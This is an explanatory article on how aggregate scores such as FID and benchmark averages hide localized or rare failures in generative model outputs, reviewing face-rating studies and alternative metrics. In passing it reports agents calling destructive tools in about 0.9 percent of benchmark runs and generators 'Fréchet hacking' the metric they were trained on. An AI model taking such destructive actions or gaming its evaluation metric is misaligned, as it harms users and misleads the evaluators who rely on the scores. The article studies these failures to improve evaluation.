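# Why aggregate quality metrics miss localized failures in model outputs

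## What an aggregate score measures and how a small failure disappears from it

A generative model is a computer program that produces new images, text, sound or code after training on a large collection of examples. Developers usually compare these models by an aggregate metric, a single number that summarizes the quality of many outputs or of all parts of one output. The usual metric for images is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares thousands of generated pictures with thousands of real ones. The usual metric for language models is an average score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed marking method. Such a metric can rank models correctly and still hardly change when one of them draws a hand with six fingers or gives one dangerous answer in ten thousand. This is mainly a result of arithmetic, but it also depends on what developers choose to measure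 and which inputs they try.

### Why developers use one number

No development team can look at everything its model produces. To calculate an FID, teams normally generate 50,000 images, and a computer turns them into one score without anyone looking at them. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, call FID the field's de facto metric for nearly a decade. Human judgment takes far more work. Jia, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions*, had at least three experts rate each of 210,000 generated images on 14 qualities, for a total of some 8.8 million ratings.

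Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes how the benchmarking company currently scores language models. Version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine evaluations, in which knowledge work, coding, science and general abilities count for a quarter each. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that running an earlier version cost about $1,200 for GPT-5.5 at medium effort and $4,800 for Claude Opus 4.7 at maximum effort. The two had the same score, so a buyer could see at once that GPT-5.5 reached it at a quarter of the cost, which would be hard to see from nine separate tables.

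A single scale also shows progress over time. Epoch AI, a research group, scores GPT-4 of March 2023 at 126.19 points and Gemini 1.5 Pro of September 2024 at 132.69 on the same scale. Developers also use aggregate scores during training to decide whether a change helped. Yang's team started with an image generator that had an FID of 3.31 (lower is better) and tried a training method that draws its statistics from a store of recent images. The method worsened the FID to 3.84 without a store and improved it to 0.89 with a store of 50,000 images.

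Averaging over several runs also gives a steadier score than a single run, where a run is one sampled output or one complete attempt at a task. A language model picks its words partly at random, so two runs can end differently. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting tasks, ranks models by the share of marking criteria they meet, averaged over three runs. It gives partial credit, according to the paper, to separate models that complete most of a task from models that fail outright.

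The choice of aggregate score often has little effect on how systems rank. *EverydayBench* (2026), which covers everyday digital work, ranked 19 combinations of model and software by their mean score and again by the share of runs that scored at least 85 percent. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.902, where 1 would mean an identical order. But the pass rate itself depends heavily on the threshold, which a ranking doesn't show. Of all runs, 53.9 percent scored at least 75 percent and only 7.4 percent scored at least 95 percent, so roughly six in seven of the runs that met the lower threshold missed the higher one.

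### Localized and rare failures

A localized failure is a fault in a small part of an otherwise good output. *Detecting GAN Generated Errors* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) describes such a case, a generated image that is perfect except in a single area. Newer generators still produce such images. The detector in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) flagged fused fingers on a sword grip and a duck with an anatomically implausible neck.

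This also happens in text. *GDP.pdf* (Garre, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that professionals had written about real documents. One task was to list, in order, the first five companies to offer paid bereavement leave. The answer is in a table several pages long, and a footnote changes the date for Mastercard, which removes it from the first five. Most models never used the footnote, so their lists were wrong even though they read fluently.

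A rare failure is one that occurs in a small share of outputs, whatever part of the output it affects. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), for example, agents (language models that act through software tools) called a destructive tool in 75 of the 8,496 runs where one was available, or 0.9 percent. The share of outputs with a given failure is called its prevalence, and it is meaningful only for a stated distribution of inputs. Garre and colleagues kept a question only if at least two leading models had failed it badly, so their reported pass rates, from 2 to 30.7 percent, describe deliberately hard questions and would differ for ordinary document work.

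A failure can be localized, rare, or both. An image generator that draws a sixth finger on every third hand has a localized failure that is common. A chatbot that replies in the wrong language once in 10,000 conversations has a rare failure that spoils the whole reply. If a model drafts 400-word hospital discharge letters and gets a single dose wrong in one letter out of 5,000, the failure is both localized and rare. The error occupies one word in two million, so an average over all the words will not reveal it, even though the wrong dose may well affect the patient who takes it.

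### Feature embeddings and the FID formula

A generated picture has no original to compare it with pixel by pixel, so image metrics use feature embeddings instead. A feature embedding is the list of numbers a trained network uses to represent an image or a text. The FID uses Inception-v3, a network trained to recognize objects in photographs, which represents each image as 2,048 numbers. The FID is a distributional metric, meaning that it compares a set of generated outputs with a set of real ones and does not score individual outputs.

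To compute it, a developer passes the real images through the network and records two things about their embeddings, the mean and the covariance. The developer then does the same for the generated images and combines the four results:

FID = ||m_r − m_g||² + Tr(S_r + S_g − 2(S_r S_g)^(1/2))

Here m_r is the average embedding of the real images and m_g that of the generated ones, each a list of 2,048 averages. The squared double bars give the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries in the two lists. S_r and S_g are the covariance matrices, 2,048-by-2,048 tables that record how much each feature varies from image to image and how much each pair of features varies together. The power of one half is the matrix square root, a table that gives S_r S_g when multiplied by itself. Tr, the trace, is the sum of the entries on a table's diagonal. If the embedding had only one number,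 the formula would be the squared difference between the two means plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. Two image sets with the same mean embedding and covariance matrix score 0.

*A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (Wu, 2026) explains the result as the distance between two Gaussian distributions (many-dimensional bell curves), one representing the real embeddings and the other the generated ones. Gaussians are used more for convenience than accuracy, since Jia and colleagues point out that actual embeddings are often skewed or fall into several clusters.

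The formula also explains why FID requires so many images, since a reliable estimate of a table with 2,048 rows and columns takes far more than 2,048 of them. FID therefore describes a population of images. Zhu and colleagues objected early on that neither FID nor its predecessor, the Inception Score, can grade a single image or locate what is wrong in it.

### Averaging within one output

A failure can disappear from an aggregate score in four ways: averaging within an output dilutes it, a representation or summary discards it, averaging across outputs dilutes it, or nobody measures the affected property or tries the inputs that trigger the failure.

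Averaging within a single output can hide a large error in a small area. Suppose an image of 256 by 256 pixels, with brightness running from 0 for black to 1 for white, is correct except in a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, where every pixel is off by 0.5. Mean squared error is the average, over pixels, of the squared difference between the value produced and the correct one. It is 0.25 inside the patch, but the patch holds only 256 of the image's 65,536 pixels, so the error for the whole image is 0.25 × 256 / 65,536, or about 0.001. An image in which every pixel is off by 1/32 has exactly the same error. A viewer could easily overlook that slight shift, while the patch is big enough to cover an eye in a portrait.

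Marking schemes for text do the same with criteria instead of pixels. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) gave language models long professional tasks and scored each attempt against a list of yes-or-no criteria. In one task, an employee of a fund administrator asks whether anything should stop a new client's first reports from going out. Someone has entered a share price quoted in South African cents as if it were in rand, so a position worth about $260,000 appears as $26 million. The list for this task has 20 equally weighted criteria. A model can find the error, state its size, satisfy 19 criteria and still advise releasing the reports with the position uncorrected once someone has confirmed how the price is quoted. It would score 95 percent, even though the criterion it missed determines whether the client receives a false report.

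Near-complete attempts are also common. The strongest system in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, met every criterion in 24.7 percent of healthcare attempts and at least nine tenths of the criteria in 62.4 percent, so more than a third of its attempts were almost complete but missed something. Because the criteria carry no weights, these percentages don't show how often a missing item was decisive.

Some current evaluations have rules against this kind of dilution. One of the nine evaluations that Artificial Analysis lists in its Intelligence Index gives a task zero if the model breaks a guardrail, meaning a condition that was true at the start and had to stay true. Another, a coding test, gives zero for failing any blocking check. Artificial Analysis also has its own version of GDP.pdf, where the headline figure is the share of attempts that satisfy every criterion.

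### A representation or summary that discards the fault

When averaging dilutes a fault, a developer could still find it by looking at the parts before they are averaged, but a representation of the output can remove the fault altogether. *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images* (2026) does this deliberately. Generated images may show odd lips or six fingers and look good otherwise, and the paper tests whether real and generated images become statistically alike once such errors are removed. One method replaces each face with a segmentation mask, a map that records only where each region is, so a conspicuous artifact on one generated face disappears.

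Feature embeddings can have this effect without anyone intending it. Jia and colleagues trace it to two steps. First, training for recognition rewards a network for ignoring texture and sharpness, since it should recognize a dog even in a blurred photograph, but people judge image quality partly by those properties. Second, the network computes features at each position of a grid laid over the image, and pooling averages them into one list. This is again averaging within an output, but hidden inside the metric. If the grid has 64 positions and a fault changes the features at one of them, a sixty-fourth of the change remains after pooling.

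Results from Yang and colleagues suggest that the loss is substantial. They scored 50,000 real photographs held out from the reference set and got an FID of 1.68. Many recent generators score 1.5 or lower, and the best of their own reached 0.72, so by FID these generators' images are closer to the reference set than other real photographs are. Yet when people compared images in pairs, they preferred the real ones to those from the strongest generator tested. In a separate comparison of one generator after several kinds of further training, the version with the lowest FID did not produce the best-looking images. Neither finding separates small faults from other visible differences, such as object structure, so it is still unknown how much of the gap between FID and human judgment comes from localized failures. The gap can also widen when developers train a generator directly on a Fréchet distance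 such as FID. The generator's statistics then improve quickly under the embedding used in training but much more slowly under others, which *AdvFD* (2026) calls "Fréchet hacking."

A common way to grade answers about documents is to measure how closely their wording matches a reference answer. Garre and colleagues rejected this method because a list that names nearly all the right companies in nearly the right words scores high even when it includes the one company that a footnote rules out.

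Plain accuracy counts wrong answers but doesn't show how they failed. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, Yang and Hou (2026) examined outputs limited to 2,048 tokens (word fragments) and found that 49 of 450 answers by Qwen models to mathematics problems reached the limit without giving a final answer. Accuracy counts these the same as wrong solutions, although they may need a different fix. Five of 300 answers by DeepSeek models also reached the limit without a final answer, and none did when the limit was raised to 8,192 tokens.

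*Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) describes a case in which a model correctly refused a request, but the automatic grader gave it a zero because the refusal's wording did not match the grader's text pattern. Finding this grading error required reading the transcript.

### Averaging across outputs

The same arithmetic applies when scores are averaged across many answers. Suppose 10,000 answers average 90 points out of 100, and one answer that deserved 90 gets 0. The mean drops by 90 / 10,000, or 0.009, to 89.991. This is less than the variation expected by chance. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the mean of 10,000 scores varies by about 0.1 points from one sample to the next. Lowering the mean by one point would take about 111 such failures. The FID is even less sensitive to a rare fault, because it changes roughly with the square of the fault's prevalence.

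A small failure can disappear from an aggregate score even when each task is marked strictly. The guardrail test in the Intelligence Index has 657 tasks and a weight of 5 percent. A model that breaks a guardrail in one task it would otherwise have completed gets zero for that task, but its index score falls by less than 0.01 point on a scale of 100.

In an average, improvements on some questions can also offset failures on others. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words in front of benchmark questions and compared 20 answers per question with the filler to 20 without it. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, gpt-5.4's overall accuracy fell by 2.1 points. On the tenth of questions where the filler did most harm, it fell by 26.2 points after a correction for chance variation. The older gpt-4.1 lost 19.7 points on its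 worst-hit tenth, but its overall accuracy was unchanged to one decimal place because gains on other questions offset nearly all the losses.

Made-up words are an artificial input, but the effect also appeared with random web pages. The questions affected in one model were almost unrelated to those affected in another, so developers cannot check every model against a single list of fragile questions.

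### Properties and inputs that nobody tested

An average reflects only the results that went into it. The Intelligence Index tests models mainly in English, so a model that garbled Swahili could keep its score; Artificial Analysis runs a separate index for other languages. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) argues more broadly that benchmarks do not measure how often models commit catastrophic errors. It suggests that this gap and two other weaknesses of benchmarks may explain why high-scoring models have disappointed in some companies. That explanation is a conjecture, but the gap in measurement exists even if the explanation is wrong.

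Even a prompt that can trigger a failure may not do so when tested. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) treats each response as one draw from a distribution, so a prompt with no failures in a few samples may still have some probability of failure. If a prompt fails once in a thousand runs, five runs will usually show no failures. A better metric cannot detect the failure if none of the sampled responses contains it.

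### Evaluation before the averaging

Developers have three main remedies. Per-instance evaluation means judging each output, or each part of it, separately before averaging. Zhu and colleagues did this with a network that estimates whether each pixel belongs to an error. In human-rated evaluation, people judge whole outputs or mark the faulty parts. A targeted probe is a test designed to elicit or reveal one suspected kind of failure, such as a task that gives an agent access to a destructive tool.

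## Generated faces judged by 20 people

A simple way to check the FID is to show people images from generators with different scores and ask whether each one looks real. Nierula, Melnik and colleagues (2026) did this with faces in *Beyond FID*, a Eurographics short paper. On average, people accepted more faces as real when the FID was lower. But they still rejected some faces from the best-scoring versions of the generator, apparently often because of the glasses or the skin.

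### The experiment

The faces came from CGS-GAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other, one to generate images and the other to distinguish them from real ones. The team trained CGS-GAN on a version of Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), a widely used collection of portraits, that had been cleaned to control for objects covering part of the face.

During training, the team saved copies of the generator, called checkpoints, each with its own FID. They kept 24, with FIDs from 20.84 down to 4.68, and took 30 faces from each. In pilot tests, people had consistently recognized faces as fake when the FID was above 20.84. The team also used the truncation trick, which keeps a generator's random inputs close to their average. This produces more typical faces with fewer defects, but less variety.

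Twenty people aged 22 to 39 judged these 720 faces and 720 photographs in random order. Each image appeared for 350 milliseconds, and the participant then pressed a key for "real" or "fake." The researchers chose this duration because earlier work suggested it is long enough for people to consciously perceive a face and for the brain to register how real it looks.

### Acceptance fell as the FID rose

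The team fitted a logistic regression to estimate how the odds of a "real" answer change with the FID. The coefficient was −0.32, so each point of FID multiplies the odds by about 0.73. If people call faces from one checkpoint real half the time, the model predicts 42 percent for a checkpoint one point worse and 17 percent for one five points worse. The standard error was 0.004, so chance does not plausibly explain the trend.

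This test is easier for the FID than it may seem, because generators usually produce better faces as training goes on and the researchers kept a checkpoint only if its FID was lower than that of the one before. Ranking these checkpoints by training time would therefore give exactly the same order as ranking them by FID. The informative checkpoints would have been the ones the researchers left out, where the FID got worse as training continued.

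The regression also includes the photographs, with an assigned FID of 0. They account for half of all the answers, so the coefficient does not purely measure how acceptance changed between checkpoints. Real photographs also do not necessarily score 0: the held-out photographs that Yang and colleagues tested had an FID of 1.68. According to the Eurographics paper, the photographs got lower ratings on average than the high-quality generated faces. Still, acceptance generally declined across the 24 checkpoints alone. Some neighboring checkpoints differ by as little as 0.03 points, and the study did not test whether people could tell those apart.

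### How far the participants agreed

Participants often disagreed about the same face. The paper measures this with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance:

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement between people who judged the same image. D_e is the disagreement expected if their answers did not depend on the image. Alpha is 1 if everyone agrees about every image and 0 if they agree no more than by chance. The study's alpha was 0.301, so people disagreed about 70 percent as often as they would by chance. For example, if half of all answers were "real," two people judging the same image would give different answers about 35 percent of the time.

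Some of this disagreement came from differences in how readily people answered "real." The variance between participants, estimated by regression, was 0.98 on the log-odds scale. If a typical participant called a face real half the time, someone one standard deviation more lenient would call it real about 73 percent of the time, and someone one standard deviation stricter about 27 percent. Participants differed most on the better checkpoints and differed less as the faces got worse.

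Response times added information that the choice between two keys did not record. Participants took longer to reject faces from good checkpoints than from poor ones, but the time they took to accept a face hardly changed with the FID. If the regression uses seconds, as the paper's graph does, rejections slowed by an estimated 15 milliseconds or so for each one-point drop in FID, or roughly a quarter of a second between the worst and best checkpoints. The researchers interpret a quick answer as a confident one, although nobody asked the participants how sure they were. Under that interpretation, response times could distinguish an obvious fake from one that nearly passed, even if everyone rejected both.

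### Glasses, skin and the area around the eyes

The researchers then looked at faces whose ratings did not fit the FID of the checkpoint that generated them, and described three kinds of failure. Some faces had irregular skin texture, a fine-grained defect that should barely affect statistics computed from whole images. Others had badly drawn glasses, which people notice easily, but the researchers argue that these have too little influence on the Inception-v3 embedding. A third group looked coherent overall but slightly implausible, particularly around the eyes.

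Badly drawn glasses led people to reject faces from checkpoints with a low FID, while well-drawn glasses made faces from checkpoints with a high FID look more real. When a checkpoint had both a low FID and high human ratings, the selected faces consistently had no glasses. Well-drawn glasses may have helped by hiding part of the eye region, where other faces looked wrong, but the study did not test this.

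### One score for a whole set of faces

An FID applies to a checkpoint, not a single image, although the paper describes these cases as the FID overestimating or underestimating the quality of an image. All 30 faces from the best checkpoint have the label 4.68 only because they came from that checkpoint. A good generator can still produce a bad face, so a face that everyone rejects at an FID of 4.68 does not contradict the score.

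The Eurographics study doesn't show that the FID is insensitive to bad glasses, because it doesn't compare two sets of faces that differ mainly in how often the glasses go wrong. If people rated two such sets very differently and the FIDs were almost the same, that would be good evidence that the FID misses this failure.

The paper also bases its three kinds of failure on selected images. The researchers did not report how many of the 720 generated faces had glasses, how many of those glasses were faulty, or how often people accepted faces with faulty glasses. Some surprising ratings may also be due to chance, because each face has only 20 ratings. If people had an even chance of accepting every generated face, about 15 of the 720 would still get five acceptances or fewer. The average for a checkpoint varies much less because it uses 600 answers.

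The study is also limited by its use of a single generator. If the cleaning of the training photographs removed some faces with glasses, the generator had fewer examples to learn from, which may partly explain its trouble with glasses. The researchers think the cause lies in the embedding, so they expect similar failures in other GANs trained on similar data, but they did not test any.

The study shows that, over a wide range, the FID ranked one generator's checkpoints roughly as people would, but it did not identify flaws in particular faces. A developer who picked the checkpoint with an FID of 4.68 would still have had to look at its output to find the badly rendered glasses.

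### Changing one feature at a time

Part of the proposed explanation has more direct evidence. In *F?D*, Kabra and Balakrishnan heavily blurred one region in every image of a set of real FFHQ portraits and calculated the Fréchet distance between the original and blurred sets. With the Inception-v3 embedding, blurring everyone's eyes had little effect on the distance.

Kabra and Balakrishnan also made 1,427 pairs of artificial faces that differed, as far as possible, in only one attribute, and varied how common that attribute was in two sets of faces. The Inception-based distance responded most to hats and very little to whether skin was wrinkled or smooth. These experiments can test the FID in a way that individual faces cannot, because they change whole sets of images. The results support the explanation for skin and eyes, but the support is weaker for glasses, which the researchers included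 but do not name among the features that Inception-v3 neglects.

*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) includes heat maps of the image regions that most affect the distance. With Inception-v3, these regions were typically outside the face in FFHQ portraits.

### Comparing different generators

In earlier studies, the FID did worse at ranking different generators than at ranking checkpoints of the same one. In *HYPE*, Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019) had online workers each judge 50 real and 50 generated images without a time limit. A generator's score was the share of images people got wrong, so 50 percent would mean they could not tell real from generated. Across six sets of generated faces, the team found a rank correlation of −0.029 between this score and the FID, where −1 would be ideal.

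That figure depends heavily on one generator, a version of StyleGAN trained on small portraits of celebrities. It had the best human score, 50.7 percent, and by far the worst FID, 131.7. The correlation for the other five sets is −0.8. Five sets are too few to establish a strong relationship, but the result for all six is also poor evidence that there is none.

A more controlled comparison in the same study used one StyleGAN trained on FFHQ, with and without the truncation trick. People misjudged 27.6 percent of the images with truncation and 19.0 percent without it, so truncation made the faces more convincing. Yet it worsened the FID from 4.4 to 13.8, presumably because the FID also penalizes a loss of variety. This matters for the Eurographics study, which showed people only truncated faces but does not state whether its FID values were computed on truncated faces too. If they were not,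 the human judgments and the FID values describe different sets of images.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how long people needed to see an image to recognize it as real or fake. For the truncated FFHQ faces the average was 363 milliseconds, slightly longer than Nierula and colleagues' exposure time. Longer viewing might therefore have exposed more of the small faults. This would fit *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), in which 165 people took as long as they liked. Quick answers were close to chance, and accuracy rose with viewing time.

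Stein and colleagues ran the largest of the earlier comparisons, collecting 207,000 answers from more than 1,000 people about images from 41 generators. The generators were trained on four image collections. The FID correlated strongly with how often people mistook generated images for real ones on only one of these, a collection of tiny pictures called CIFAR10.

The mismatch often involved diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. People found their images the most realistic in three of the four collections, but GANs often had lower FIDs. On FFHQ faces, people rated the two types about equally. The researchers checked whether a lack of variety explained the diffusion models' worse FIDs and found that it did not.

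These results are compatible with the good ordering in the Eurographics study. Checkpoints of one generator probably make similar kinds of mistakes, and fewer of them as training continues. Different generators can make different kinds of mistakes, which may affect the embedding and human viewers to different degrees. In a possible example from *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (Walton, 2025), StyleGAN3 had a lower FID than Walton's own face generator (2.79 against 4.17), but Walton saw more visual defects in StyleGAN3's faces. This is weak evidence by itself because Walton was judging a competing generator, but it agrees with the larger study.

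### Diffusion models and other kinds of image

The closest parallel with a diffusion model comes from medicine. Barr, Karmur and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on 4,963 neck X-rays for *Expert Validation of Synthetic Cervical Spine Radiographs*, and its FID fell as training continued. They then showed eight specialists 50 groups of four images, each with one real X-ray and one generated image from each of three checkpoints. The specialists identified the real X-ray 29 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing.

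On a four-point realism scale, the average ratings were 3.23, 3.26 and 3.32 from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, and 3.32 for the real X-rays. The ratings rose slightly as the FID fell. None of the checkpoints differed significantly from the real X-rays, and the paper reports no test of the checkpoints against each other.

But the researchers had manually removed X-rays with implausible anatomy, such as a windpipe behind the spine, before the specialists saw the images. When they screened a larger set of 27,000 images for publication, they removed about a quarter, with a greater proportion from the earlier checkpoints. They had calculated the FID before screening, so the falling score was compatible with thousands of images that a person could reject on sight.

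Whether the FID follows image quality also depends on which real images it uses for comparison. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) ran the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 15 to 50 denoising steps. More steps generally gave better images. The FID also improved when the comparison images were faces, from FFHQ or another portrait collection, but it got worse with three collections of varied scenes and objects.

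In those varied collections, FID was more closely related to how well the generated images covered the range of real ones than to the quality of each image. Lee and Pak measured quality with ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences, so their result still needs checking with people. But it suggests that the good ordering in the Eurographics study may be partly because the study used faces.

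Some newer generators have a low FID but produce obvious faults. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) describes distorted faces and a malformed scuba diver from two generators with FIDs as low as 3.85 and 7.74. Human ratings can also hide such details. Yang and colleagues found a preference for real photographs based on 2,929 votes from 17 people, including some votes that compared generators with each other. Each vote compared two grids of nine images, so it does not show which image, or which part of an image, determined the choice.

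The Eurographics result that good generated faces got higher ratings than photographs may not hold for diffusion models either. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, people classified 37 percent of real faces as real, but only 21 percent of faces from a diffusion model as real. But in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, participants recognized only about 20 percent of faces made with ChatGPT as synthetic.

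*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) offers a better way to record what reveals that an image is generated. It draws on about 750,000 judgments from 50,444 people. In the main part of the study, accuracy on individual generated images ranged from 32 to 99 percent. Four researchers independently marked the faults in 218 of the harder images, and colleagues then reviewed their notes.

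Nearly a third of those images had anatomical faults, and similar shares had an artificial style or objects that could not work, such as a backpack strap that merges into a jacket. The procedure Kamali and colleagues used would also work for the 720 GAN faces, whose ratings are public, though their study did not test the FID. Researchers could label every pair of glasses as well drawn or faulty and estimate how much each kind affected acceptance among faces from the same checkpoint.

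## Visual noise that scored better than photographs

In the face-rating study, FID mostly matched people's judgments of which checkpoint was better, but it can also give better scores to images that nobody would accept. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) produced 512 small images of visual noise and compared them with photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures. The noise had an FID of 24.7 (lower is better), while a separate set of 512 real ImageNet photographs had an FID of 58.6.

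The noise example is artificial, but it shows what information the FID discards. The same formula also shows how little a rare failure changes the score. Most of the many proposed replacements for the FID detect more kinds of difference between two sets of images, but only a few can identify which image is faulty or which part of it.

### How noise can match photographs

Chen started with random pixels and kept Inception-v3, the network that computes the embeddings, fixed. An optimizer then adjusted the pixels of all 512 images until the mean and covariance of their embeddings were close to those of the reference photographs. The procedure did not reward images for looking like objects or scenes.

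The FID formula uses only the mean and covariance, which are the first two moments of a distribution. Chen gives a short proof that under any such score, every distribution of embeddings with some variation in it is at distance 0 from a different distribution. If the original distribution is not Gaussian, the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance is an example. If it is Gaussian, a finite set of points one standard deviation to either side of the mean in each independent direction has the same two moments. The proof holds for every embedding, so a better network changes which sets of images the score fails to distinguish, but there will always be some.

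The photographs scored poorly mainly because the sample was small. Two very large random sets of photographs from one collection would have nearly equal means and covariances, and an FID near 0. With 512 images per set, the means differ by chance and the covariances differ much more, which raises the FID. A set of 512 embeddings can vary in at most 511 independent directions, so each covariance estimate has no variance in three quarters of the 2,048 dimensions, and the directions with variance are not the same in the two sets.

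Larger samples reduce the effect. When Chen compared embeddings of two sets of real images from another collection, the FID fell from 24.3 with 2,000 images per set to 1.99 with 25,000. In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) compared random subsets of ImageNet's training photographs with the full training set and got an FID of 4.13 with 10,000 photographs and 0.85 with 50,000.

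The noise escaped this penalty because the optimizer fitted it to one reference set, including that set's random quirks. Chen also constructed a distribution of embeddings with two clusters and the same underlying moments as real images, without fitting it to a particular sample. It scored 24.5 to real images' 24.3 in one comparison, and 2.00 to their 1.99 in another. With enough images, then, a set with the right moments ties with photographs but does not beat them. The tie is still a failure of the metric, because the two distributions are very different.

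### How the FID responds to a rare fault

The noise images are an extreme case in which every image is wrong. A single feature is enough to show what happens when only a few are wrong, because *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) shows that the distance is a sum of contributions from separate directions in embedding space.

Suppose that real images have mean 0 and variance 1 in this direction. A generator matches them perfectly, except that a share e of its images has a fault that shifts the feature by d. The generated images then have mean ed and variance 1 + e(1 − e)d², and the FID formula gives

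FID = (ed)² + (√(1 + e(1 − e)d²) − 1)²

The first term is the squared difference between the means, which is e²d². In the second term, the square root is about 1 + ed²/2 when e is small, so the term is about e²d⁴/4. The total is therefore about e²(d² + d⁴/4). It grows with the square of the prevalence, so a fault that becomes half as common contributes a quarter as much.

An exception occurs when real images hardly vary in the direction of the fault. If their variance is 0, the second term becomes e(1 − e)d² and the two terms add up to exactly ed², so the FID grows in proportion to the prevalence. The table gives both cases for a fault with d = 3.

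| Share of faulty images | FID if real images have variance 1 | FID if real images have variance 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.00003 | 0.009 |
| 1% | 0.003 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.21 | 0.9 |

So a fault unlike anything in the photographs is easier to detect than one that resembles ordinary variation, provided the network has a feature for it. Even the larger numbers are small compared with the FIDs of real generators, which are usually above 1.

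Real generators' images also already differ from the photographs, and a new fault can happen to offset that difference. Suppose the generator's mean for the feature is 0.1 too low, which contributes 0.01 to the FID. If 1 percent of its images develop a fault that shifts the feature up by 3, the mean rises to −0.07 and the feature's total contribution falls to about 0.007, so the score improves even though the generator has become worse.

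These figures describe a shift in the embedding, after pooling over the image grid has already weakened any localized fault. If a fault would shift a feature by 3 when it filled the picture but affects only one position out of 64, the shift after pooling is 3/64, or about 0.05. At a prevalence of 1 percent, the FID for the variance-1 case then drops from 0.003 to about 0.0000002. In practice a fault also changes the features at neighboring positions, so pooling weakens it less than this, but pooling and rarity still both reduce its effect on FID.

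Splitting the distance by direction can at least show what kind of difference contributes most to it. Lee and Kim compared images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with photographs of everyday scenes and found that one direction out of 2,048 accounted for 24 percent of the FID. That direction mainly separated simple pictures of a single subject from cluttered ones, and the generator's images were too simple. This is useful to a developer, but it describes the whole set and does not identify any particular image.

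### Better features and other distances

Most early fixes still compared two sets of images but changed the features or the distance. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) gave one reason to change the features. Inception-v3 learned to sort ImageNet pictures into classes, and its embeddings remain close to those classifications. The researchers found that matching how often each class appeared among the network's top guesses for real and generated images could lower the FID substantially without improving the images. In one case, a FastGAN generator pretrained on ImageNet reached an FID comparable to StyleGAN2's, although people rated its images as worse.

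Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, replaced both parts. Their metric, CMMD, takes its embeddings from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million images with captions, and compares them by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). A function called a kernel rates the similarity of two embeddings, from 1 if they are identical toward 0 as they move apart. The squared MMD is then

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

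where k is the kernel, x and x′ are two real images, y and y′ are two generated ones, and E is the average over all such pairs. The result is 0 if images are on average as similar across the two sets as within them. With the Gaussian kernel in CMMD, this happens only if the two distributions are the same, so matching two moments is no longer enough.

The team tested both metrics on Muse, a text-to-image model that refines a picture in steps. Raters compared images from the full process and a shortened one for 1,633 prompts, preferring the full version in 92.5 percent of comparisons and the shortened one in 6.9 percent. The shortened version had the better FID, 18.42 against 21.40, but the full version had the better CMMD. In another test, the researchers replaced about a fifth of the codes from which a decoder rebuilds each Muse image. The pictures became visibly worse, yet the FID improved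 from 21.40 to 18.02. An offsetting mismatch like the one in the example above could produce this result, though the experiment does not establish the cause.

CMMD also needs fewer images, because it has no large covariance table to estimate. But it responds to rare faults no better than the FID does in the ordinary case. If a share e of the images is faulty and the rest match the real ones, the squared MMD is exactly e² times its value for a set in which every image is faulty. The squared MMD cannot exceed 2, and CMMD multiplies it by 1,000. So a fault in 1 percent of the images, however extreme, adds at most 0.2 to the CMMD of an otherwise perfect generator. For comparison, the two versions of Muse that raters could easily tell apart scored 0.721 and 0.951, a difference of 0.23.

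The choice of kernel matters too. An older metric, the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), uses a polynomial kernel that responds only to the first three moments. Chen's noise images got a slightly better KID than the held-out photographs. Changing the features or the kernel also doesn't remove the dependence on the reference photographs described in the previous section. Lee and Pak repeated their experiment with KID, and separately with embeddings from DINOv2, a network trained on unlabeled images. Whether the score improved along with image quality still depended on the reference collection.

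### A test that reports how two sets differ

Chen's replacement, ZID, still compares sets of images but produces more than one number. It pools the real and generated images and measures the similarity of every pair in three ways, one based on ranked neighbors and two on Gaussian kernels of different widths. It then adds up the similarities within the real set and within the generated set, shuffles the labels "real" and "generated" at random many times, and recalculates the totals after each shuffle. If the two sets come from the same distribution, the totals for the true labels should be similar to those for the shuffled labels.

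The noise images got a ZID score of 17.2, higher than any of 499 shuffles. The held-out photographs got 0.86, and about a third of the shuffles scored at least that high. ZID therefore correctly rated the photographs as better than the noise, even with only 512 images in each set.

ZID also shows whether generated images are too alike or too scattered, by comparing how much they resemble each other with how much real images do. Chen varied a diffusion model's guidance, a setting that controls how strongly its images are pushed toward the requested class. The FID was lowest at a guidance of 2 and rose on either side. ZID showed that the images were too scattered at a guidance of 1 and too alike at 8, problems that need opposite corrections.

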